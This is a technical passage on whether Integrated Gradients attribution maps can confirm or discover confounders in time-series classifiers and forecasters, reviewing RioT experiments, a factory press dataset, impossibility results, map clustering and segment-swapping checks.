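On the Energy dataset, the forecasting network TiDE had a mean squared error of 0.26 on clean test data when trained without the copied future values and 1.19 when trained with them. The penalty reduced the error to 0.52, still twice the error without the copied values. The loophole in the averaged map could explain part of the gap, but so could a penalty that was too weak or that stopped the model from using the start of the input at all. With the penalty, the error on the training data rose from 0.28 to 0.53, as expected if the model relied less on the copied values.

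With the repeated impulses, the penalty reduced TiDE's test error on Energy from 0.34 to 0.21, below the unconfounded model's 0.26. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the impulses made the model more robust by adding variety to the training data. Removing a confounder can't explain why a model does better than one that never had it. Lower test error is good evidence that the revised model forecasts better, but some of the improvement may have other causes than reduced reliance on the confounder.

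There is little other work to compare these forecasting results with. *PhysAttNet* (2026) describes explanation-guided training as comparatively rare in time-series forecasting. Its own approach combines physical constraints in the training objective with a structured form of attention, the mechanism that weights different parts of the input.

### Two confounders at once

A model that loses one shortcut can switch to another. To test this, Kraus and colleagues modified the Sleep data by adding both a sine segment and a sine wave that runs through the whole series.

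| FCN on Sleep | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both confounders, no penalty | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the time steps only | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Penalty on the frequencies only | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Both penalties | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| No confounder | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Neither penalty was enough by itself, because the model could still get nearly every training series right by using the remaining confounder. The frequency penalty alone slightly lowered test accuracy. Training accuracy fell sharply only with both penalties, which also raised test accuracy to 0.48.

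Finding and correcting one confounder therefore doesn't make a model safe to use. The kind of map also matters, because a map over time steps may reveal only the sine segment.

### Few marks and wrong marks

Marking thousands of series by hand would take a long time, so Kraus and colleagues also tested RioT with masks for only some of them. With 5 per cent of the series marked, the FCN's accuracy on Fault Detection A rose from 0.74 to 0.88, compared with 0.93 when all were marked. On Sleep, it rose from 0.10 to 0.53, compared with 0.54 with full marking. TiDE's error on Energy fell from 1.19 to 0.60, compared with 0.52 with full marking.

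A few marks can have a large effect because the confounder follows the same pattern in many series. The same network processes all the series, so making it less sensitive to the pattern in one also affects the others. A few marks may not be enough for a confounder that looks different each time, such as irregular interference from nearby equipment.

RioT's performance fell only slightly when 10 per cent of the feedback marked random time steps or frequencies instead of the confounder. A consistent error is more harmful than random ones. If a person mistakes a real sign of disease for an artefact and marks it in every recording, the penalty will train the model to ignore it.

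The 2025 version of the paper adds a test with shapelets, short patterns taken from the training data. The classifier recognised 20 such patterns instead of reading individual time steps, and four of the patterns contained the planted sine segment. The penalty raised its accuracy on FordA from 0.72 to 0.82, compared with 0.89 without the confounder. Kraus and colleagues argue that people find it easier to judge shapes than isolated time steps. They also suggest that fixed rules or other AI models could supply the marks, though this could introduce new errors.

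### The factory press

Planted confounders are simpler than those in real recordings, so Kraus and colleagues also tested RioT on Production Press Sensor Data (P2S), which they recorded on a machine that forms metal parts. A sensor measures the force during each stroke, and the model has to classify the run as normal or defective. The researchers produced the defects by changing the hardness of the springs that hold the metal down, which made the parts tear.

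They ran the press at six speeds, from 80 to 225 strokes per minute, in both normal and defective condition. Speed doesn't affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the friction and the force of the impact. In the confounded training data, all the normal runs are slow and all the defective ones are fast:

| Data | Speeds of normal runs | Speeds of defective runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded training data | 80, 100, 150 | 175, 200, 225 |
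| Test data for those models | 175, 200, 225 | 80, 100, 150 |
| Unconfounded training data | 80, 150, 200 | 80, 150, 200 |
| Test data for the unconfounded model | 100, 175, 225 | 100, 175, 225 |

In P2S, speed naturally affects the force, but the researchers created the link between speed and defects by choosing which runs to include in the training data. P2S is still more realistic than a planted sine wave, because speed changes the recordings in several places and in ways that nobody designed.

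An expert identified four regions of the series that vary with speed. They correspond to the moments when a plate presses down on the metal, when forming begins, when forming ends, and when the plate lifts off. The IG maps showed that the FCN focused on the two middle regions, so the researchers first applied the penalty there. New maps showed that the model still relied on other wrong regions, so they extended the mask to all four.

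| FCN on P2S | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded, no penalty | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Penalty on two regions | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on four regions | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Unconfounded training data | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The test data reverse the link between speed and defects, so a model that relied only on speed would get every test recording wrong. The confounded model's accuracy was 0.66, so it must also have used real signs of a defect. The reversal makes this a stricter test than the one with planted confounders, where the misleading pattern was absent.

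Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points with the full mask, which suggests that the model relied less on speed. The benefit of the second correction is less certain because the difference between 0.78 and 0.82 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. These standard deviations also measure only the variation between training runs. The 2,264 recordings come from 12 runs of the press, one for each combination of speed and condition, so another set of press runs might give different results.

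The unconfounded model's accuracy of 0.95 is only a rough target because that model was tested on different data. The revised model may also have fallen short of it for several other reasons. The marked regions include the start and end of forming, where a tearing part might well change the force, so the penalty may have discouraged the model from using real evidence. Speed may also leave traces outside the four regions. The researchers resampled every recording to 4,096 steps, and a fast stroke has fewer original measurements than a slow one, which could affect how smooth the whole series looks.

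The wrong regions that appeared after the first correction have two possible explanations. The model may have relied on them from the start, with scores too small to notice next to those in the middle, or it may have switched to them when the penalty made the middle regions less useful. Summing the original scores in the outer regions would help to distinguish these explanations, as would replacing the outer readings in the original model's input and measuring the change in its predictions. If the model used the outer regions all along, the first map was misleading about them.

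### A low score inside the mask

After training with the penalty, the IG map has lower scores inside the mask. Because the penalty trains the model to lower these scores, the drop shows that the training worked as designed, but doesn't establish that the model stopped using the readings there. Kraus and colleagues, however, present such maps from P2S as showing that the model ignores the marked regions.

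For example, let x₁ be a confounder and x₂ a relevant reading, and suppose the model computes

F = 2·x₁·x₂ − x₁

For the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the slope for the confounder x₁ is 2α − 1 along the path, which rises from −1 to 1 and averages zero. x₁ therefore scores 0, so marking it adds nothing to the penalty, and IG gives the full output of 1 to x₂. Yet setting x₁ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, and it stays at 0 whatever x₂ is, so the model can't produce a positive output without the confounder. Testing the model on data without the confounder would reveal this dependence.

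In the digit experiment, Friedrich and colleagues checked the corrected network with several attribution methods. The table gives the percentage of pixels in the grey squares that each method highlighted. The penalty applied only to the plain gradient. LIME, which doesn't use gradients, alters parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

| Attribution method | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
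|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| IG | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% |

The plain gradient and IG suggest that the network now ignores the squares, while Grad-CAM and LIME still highlight them. Friedrich and colleagues take the highlighting as a sign that the network still relies on the squares to some extent, and recommend penalising several kinds of map at once. However, the network's test accuracy of 98.8 per cent matches that of a network trained without the squares. Since the test images had random squares, the network can't have relied on them much. Grad-CAM and LIME may therefore have overstated the squares' importance. In this case, the accuracy is better evidence than any of the four maps.

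Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, explain why a penalty on local attributions can fail. They trained a small network to separate points on a plane and penalized its slope in the vertical direction, which was irrelevant to the task. The slope was close to zero at every training point, but the class boundary still curved between those points, so moving a point up or down could change its class. The boundary became straight only when they also forced the whole network to be very smooth, which can make it less accurate.

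They also prove a version of this result for a simpler statistical model, and say it may hold for other attribution methods that, like IG, are linear in the model's output. IG uses slopes along a whole path instead of at a single point, but with a zero baseline, most of that path consists of scaled-down series. The penalty does little to control how the model's output responds when a marked reading changes and the others keep their normal size, which is the usual difference between confounded and clean data.

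Their alternative is to alter the marked readings during training and require the model to keep giving the right answer. This targets the model's behaviour directly, but is weaker when many readings are marked. In one of their examples, each of D irrelevant inputs gives the answer exactly, while the one relevant input gives the answer plus noise with a variance of 1/K. Adding random noise to the irrelevant inputs during training leaves the relevant one with a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs but only about 0.01 for a thousand. The four marked regions in P2S cover about 1,090 time steps. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining this training with a gradient penalty.

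Other researchers have deliberately trained models to produce misleading maps. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) put the attribution map in the training loss, much as RioT does, and radically changed the maps of image classifiers without hurting their accuracy. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that one can alter a model to produce any chosen map while its class probabilities stay the same for all the data. RioT's penalty isn't meant to deceive, but it also rewards a change in the map, and a network may learn to change the map in some easier way than by ignoring the confounder.

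### How often a map would reveal the confounder

The experiments with RioT can't show how often a person would find a confounder by looking at an IG map. In the tests with planted confounders, the program already had their locations. In P2S, an expert who understood the machine identified the regions affected by speed. To measure a detection rate, researchers would need people to review maps without knowing whether there was a confounder. They would also need to include maps of models trained on clean data, so that they could count false alarms.

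Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) measured a detection rate in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, but for an automatic score based on plain gradients rather than Integrated Gradients. They added a spike to the first time step of every training series in one class. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, this reduced a network's test accuracy from 90 to 49 per cent. The spike had a clear effect on 24 of 40 two-class datasets, so adding a confounder doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it.

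Their score averages the gradient of the training error at each time step over all the series in a class, takes the absolute value, and finds the share belonging to the highest step:

Score(c) = maxₜ δ(t,c) / Σₜ δ(t,c)

δ(t,c) is the absolute average gradient at step t for class c. A score above 0.15 counts as a detection. The method found the class with the spike in 19 of the 24 datasets and detected nothing in networks trained on the original data. It wrongly flagged the other class in four of the confounded datasets.

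The absence of false alarms on clean data depends on the threshold. The highest score for a network trained on clean data was 0.146, just under the threshold, and Ibarra and colleagues don't report testing the threshold on other datasets. The score is also designed for confounders at a single time step. If a network relied equally on 50 steps, each could account for at most 2 per cent of the total, far below the threshold. The sine segments and press regions in the RioT experiments are longer confounders of this kind, and nobody has yet measured how often an IG map helps a person find them.

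## Whether it finds a confounder nobody has named

People use attribution maps to look for confounders for three purposes. An engineer who suspects that a model detects the hum of a power cable wants to confirm it. A hospital that has bought a model and has no specific suspicion wants to discover any irrelevant patterns the model uses. A regulator may want to show that a sound model doesn't rely on a confounder, which is possible only if the maps of sound models look different from those of faulty ones. The experiments with Right on Time are relevant only to confirmation, because somebody always knew where the confounder was.

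### Artefacts planted in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested IG, among other methods, on all three tasks. Their data were images: hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

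They then checked whether the models used these artefacts. They took artefact-free images that a model assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many switched to the affected class. They called a model spurious if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every artefact and every class.

To compare maps, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made four comparisons:

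- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of an image with the artefact, against an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the artefact. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's map looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the artefact. A high value is bad.
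- **False alarm against the ideal map:** the normal model's map of an image with the artefact, against the map that highlights only the artefact. A high value is bad, because the model doesn't rely on the artefact.

The table gives the results for IG.

| Comparison | Tag, hands | Tag, knees | Tag, dogs | Blur, hands | Blur, knees | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
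| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | – | – | – |

IG could highlight a visible tag in a model that used it, but often highlighted it about as much in a model that didn't. For the dog images, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.79 for the spurious model and 0.77 for the normal one, so someone who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which model they had. The gap between the two models was clear only for the hand X-rays.

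These false alarms have two possible sources. IG's baseline in this study was a black image, so a bright tag is far from the baseline and even a small slope there gives a noticeable score. A tall spike in a sensor recording would have the same effect with a zero baseline. Some of the credit may also be correct, because a model counts as normal as long as its predicted class doesn't change when the tag appears. If the tag lowers the probability of that class from 0.95 to 0.60, the model has used the tag but still counts as normal.

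The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. This may be partly because the ideal map covers the whole affected area, while a model could recognise the artefact from a few edges. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found this in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* when they added a black circle to skin images to imitate a microscope. The credit fell mainly on the circle's border, so it overlapped little with the full area of the artefact.

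Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the attribution methods reliably reveals the problem to someone who doesn't know the artefact and has only images without it. IG's cause-for-concern values are less clear-cut. By the study's own rule of thumb, they indicate weak similarity between the spurious and normal models' maps, so the maps did differ. Comparing two normal models trained from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. But a user with one model has no normal version to compare it with.

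Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The study used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, but not IG. Among people who hadn't been warned about artefacts, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. Both groups gave the normal model a 4. The maps therefore made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the spurious model. With a warning, its SmoothGrad rating was still 3. The rating fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user specifies.

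### Information that people can't see

A map may contain evidence of a confounder that people don't notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a second neural network, a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using maps from 70 networks in each group, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60 networks, using images it hadn't seen.

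The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing. In theory, the loss of a perfectly trained classifier would measure how much the two sets of maps differ, in bits. Cardozo and colleagues found that their classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this, so they report accuracy instead.

The images were computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, taken from the two-dimensional dSprites set and the three-dimensional 3dshapes set. The artefacts were a small square, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives IG's scores overall and on the hardest images, which lacked the artefact and belonged to classes that had never appeared with it.

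| Artefact | dSprites, all | dSprites, hardest | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IG maps clearly differed between the two groups of networks, even where a person could see nothing wrong. Cardozo and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the similarity index used by Adebayo and colleagues. In their tests with constructed maps, the cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for purely random ones, so the measure could hardly distinguish the two. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.82 and 0.51, respectively.

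However, the near-perfect results on the hardest 3dshapes images are puzzling, because a map that highlighted only what the network used would contain no clue there. The constructed ideal maps scored 0.49 on such images, so the classifier must have learned some other difference between the groups. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a confounder can change how a network processes unrelated classes. Alternatively, training on altered images may leave a trace in the maps that has little to do with what the network relies on. That trace might disappear with a different type of network or a different artefact.

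The classifier also learned from labelled maps of 70 networks with the same artefact it was looking for, an advantage no hospital has. The artefact was unknown only in the sense that nobody pointed it out to the reader of a map. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would better test whether it can find an artefact it has not seen before.

Even a fairly accurate detector would be a poor way to screen models if most are sound. Suppose 10 models in 100 rely on a confounder, and the detector correctly classifies 80 per cent of both faulty and sound models. It flags 8 of the 10 faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so more than two thirds of the models it flags are sound.

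### From images to time series

Both studies used only images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series. The comparison is closest for artefacts in a fixed position, such as a spike at the first time step, which resembles a hospital tag, or a sine wave that replaces a segment, which resembles a stripe. IG should be able to confirm a suspected artefact of either kind, but as with images, it risks highlighting a large artefact that the model hardly uses.

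People may be worse at finding such artefacts in time series than in images. Anyone can see that a hospital's initials aren't part of a knee, but it takes experience with a machine to know that a bump in its force curve doesn't belong there. But series that start at the same event can be averaged or overlaid, which makes a repeated artefact easier to spot than in photographs taken from different angles.

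A drift or a change of speed is more like the blur, because it alters the whole recording slightly. Suppose a sensor drifts from −0.5 to +0.5 over 1,000 time steps in every faulty recording, and the model outputs the average of the second half minus the average of the first half. The drift contributes 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5 to the output. The output's slope with respect to each time step is 0.002 in size, so with a zero baseline the drift accounts for at most 0.001 of any step's score. If the machine also vibrates between −2 and +2, the vibration contributes up to 0.004 to a step's score, but these contributions alternate in sign and cancel over each half.

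The map therefore looks like the vibration, which contributes nothing to the output. Summing the scores within each half removes the vibration and gives 0.25 for each, but someone who isn't expecting a drift is unlikely to infer one from two equal totals. Scoring frequencies would help more, because most of the credit would fall on the lowest ones.

### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer about a model from attribution scores alone. One of their tasks is to decide whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore. The user wants to know whether changing one reading by up to δ from its observed value leaves the output the same or changes it by at least ε.

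The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including IG. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each reading, each reading gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The baseline value of the reading can lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A baseline of 0 meets this condition for a reading of 1 and δ = 0.2.
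- The model could be any function with the behaviour in question near the observed value, continued elsewhere by straight-line pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attribution scores for one series can beat random guessing in the worst case at telling whether a model responds to the reading. Any such rule's lowest detection rate among models that respond is no higher than its highest false-alarm rate among models that don't.

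Suppose the series has a single reading, x = 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness fixes the IG score at F(1) − F(0), but the user wants to know how F changes as x goes from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Model F(x) | F(0) | F(1) | IG score | Between 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flat |
| max(1 − 2x, 2x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Rises with slope 2 |
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises with slope 1 |

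A score of 0 can come from a flat model or a steep one, and so can a score of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any score and any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish, a model with that score could have either behaviour.

This is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't show that networks trained on real data behave like the awkward functions in the table, so it is compatible with the high Explainer Divergence Scores. It also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple enough. For example, if a model is linear in its readings, IG recovers its behaviour exactly.

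The IG score is still meaningful despite the theorem. In the table, it correctly gives the change in output between a reading of 0 and a reading of 1, while the theorem is about changes near the observed value. The theorem also does not address what a user could learn by combining maps of many series or by running the model on altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't confined to rare cases. For models of the form F(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 per cent of cases for certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. IG was close to random guessing in almost all the tests, while plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

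These experiments changed one feature or pixel at a time, by up to 10 per cent of its range. A confounder in a time series usually covers many readings, and the important change is removing it entirely. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using IG to predict the effects of small changes than against using it to find a long artefact.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose an alternative, which is to run the model many times on altered inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response in over 90 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could search a long recording this way. Testing one suspected segment directly needs far fewer runs, and an IG map can help to choose the segment.

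### Grouping many maps

Reading attribution maps one at a time is a slow way to discover a confounder, especially if only some series contain it. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, object that most such analyses go image by image and assume that people can see the shortcut. Their method uses correlations between attribution profiles to find regions linked to an attribute such as a patient's sex. It was designed for images, but with time series the attribute could be the hospital, the sensor or the speed of a machine. The user still has to name the attribute, so the method locates a shortcut that someone already suspects.

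Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) requires no such suspicion. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presents the method, and takes its name from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. SpRAy looks for groups of similar maps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every example in one class.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of maps, exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2σ²), where ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between the two lists of scores and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
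3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to describe each map by a few numbers.
4. Apply an ordinary clustering method to those numbers, and show a person examples from each cluster.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) illustrates this with handwritten zeros, half of which are red. The maps form two clusters, one for zeros the model recognises by colour and one for zeros it recognises by shape.

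Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to electrocardiograms. They added static noise to the first second of one lead in recordings of patients with an enlarged left ventricle, and trained a convolutional network on them. Grouping the maps revealed the noise. This is direct evidence that the approach can work on time series, but it comes from one artefact in a fixed place, and the people who inspected the clusters had planted it. Both studies used LRP, so they don't show how well IG maps would cluster.

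An artefact is harder to find when its position varies between examples. Suppose two maps each have a score of 1 at a single time step and zeros elsewhere. If the step is the same in both, the squared distance between the maps is 0. If the steps are 40 and 41, it is 2, the same as for steps 40 and 900. Pahde and colleagues saw a similar problem in skin images, where rulers appear in different places. Maps of the images with rulers were scattered among the others, and formed a cluster only when Pahde and colleagues used relevance scores from a hidden layer, which represents what a feature is more than where it is.

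*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* suggests taking the Fourier transform of the maps before clustering. For time series, this could solve the timing problem, because moving a pattern along the series leaves the strengths of its frequencies almost unchanged. The transform of a finished IG map doesn't show which frequencies the model uses, but that matters less here because clustering only requires maps with the same cause to look alike.

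Clustering also depends on the artefact appearing in only some members of a class. If every faulty recording contains it, their maps may all look alike and nothing stands out. In the press data, every defective training run was fast, so there were no slow defective runs to form a contrasting group. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very unequal groups. Pahde and colleagues warn that dominant artefacts, including the static noise in their study, may not stand out as unusual concepts inside the network. An unusual cluster may instead reflect a rare disease that the model recognises correctly, so an expert has to judge each cluster.

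Ibarra and colleagues also combined many examples to get their detection rate on time series, although they averaged gradients instead of comparing maps. Their individual results show how hard it is to set an alarm threshold. They missed the planted spike in five datasets. In one of these, DodgerLoopWeekend, the score for the affected class fell from 0.067 to 0.025 after they added the spike. Adjusting the threshold for the length of the series wouldn't solve the problem. In Coffee, where they also missed the spike, the highest time step had 32 times the share it would have if all steps were equal, but in BeetleFly, a network trained on clean data reached 34 times.

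### Swapping a segment between classes

When a map or cluster suggests a segment, the user can test it by moving that segment between recordings. This adapts the check Adebayo and colleagues used to verify their spurious models. Pahde and colleagues also mention copying an artefact onto clean examples to measure a model's sensitivity to it.

Suppose a model classifies vibration recordings of pumps as sound or worn. On average, the IG maps for worn pumps put most of the positive credit on the first half-second. The user replaces that half-second in each recording of a sound pump with the same half-second from a recording of a worn pump, and vice versa. The table shows the percentage of recordings that the model classifies as worn, using invented numbers.

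| Recordings | Unchanged | Opening from the same class | Opening from the other class | Later half-second from the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pumps | 4% | 6% | 88% | 9% |
| Worn pumps | 97% | 95% | 35% | 94% |

Swapping the openings between classes shows whether the map has highlighted a section the model hardly uses. If the model hardly used the opening, the third column of percentages would be close to the first. Here, the opening of a worn pump's recording is usually enough to make the model classify a healthy pump as worn. The 35 per cent shows that the model can still recognise some worn pumps without that opening.

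Swapping openings between series of the same class shows whether the editing itself affects the prediction. Every swap creates a join, and a sudden jump there could change the prediction, much as the choice of replacement value can in a removal test. In this example, the joins have little effect. With heart recordings, the user would also have to line up the beats before swapping.

Testing the later half-second catches a different error, a low score on a segment the model relies on. The test is worth repeating on several low-scoring segments because IG gives zero to any reading that equals the baseline, even if the model relies on that reading.

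Both directions of the swap are necessary. Let a and b be the evidence in two segments, each equal to 1 in a worn recording and 0 in a sound one. The table shows what happens when the user swaps only the first segment.

| Model | Put a worn segment into a sound recording | Put a sound segment into a worn recording |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 becomes 1 | Stays at 1 |
| a × b | Stays at 0 | 1 becomes 0 |

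Testing only one direction would miss the model's reliance on the segment in one of these two cases. If several segments are redundant, swapping them together can reveal reliance that swapping them separately misses.

None of these swaps shows whether the model relies on a confounder or a real symptom. A worn bearing might rattle as the pump starts, and moving the rattle would change the predictions just as moving a confounder would. If an engineer listens to the start of the recordings and hears a click from a relay on the bench where the company tested its worn pumps, the next step is to test the model on recordings of healthy and worn pumps from a bench without the relay.

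If accuracy falls from 96 to 62 per cent, the model has probably learned the click instead of enough real signs of wear. But the second bench may differ in other ways. Adding the click to its recordings would help separate these explanations. If the model then classifies healthy pumps as worn and recognises worn pumps again, the click accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Training a new model on recordings from the second bench would show whether they contain enough evidence to detect wear.

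Even if accuracy stays at 96 per cent, the model may still follow the click when it occurs. The swap reveals this error, which the clean test misses.

The clean test also catches confounders that do not show up on any map. A change of speed alters the whole recording, so there may be no segment to swap. The user can still collect recordings of healthy and worn parts at the same speeds and check whether the model is still accurate. The user doesn't need to know how speed affects the signal, but somebody has to think of varying the speed.
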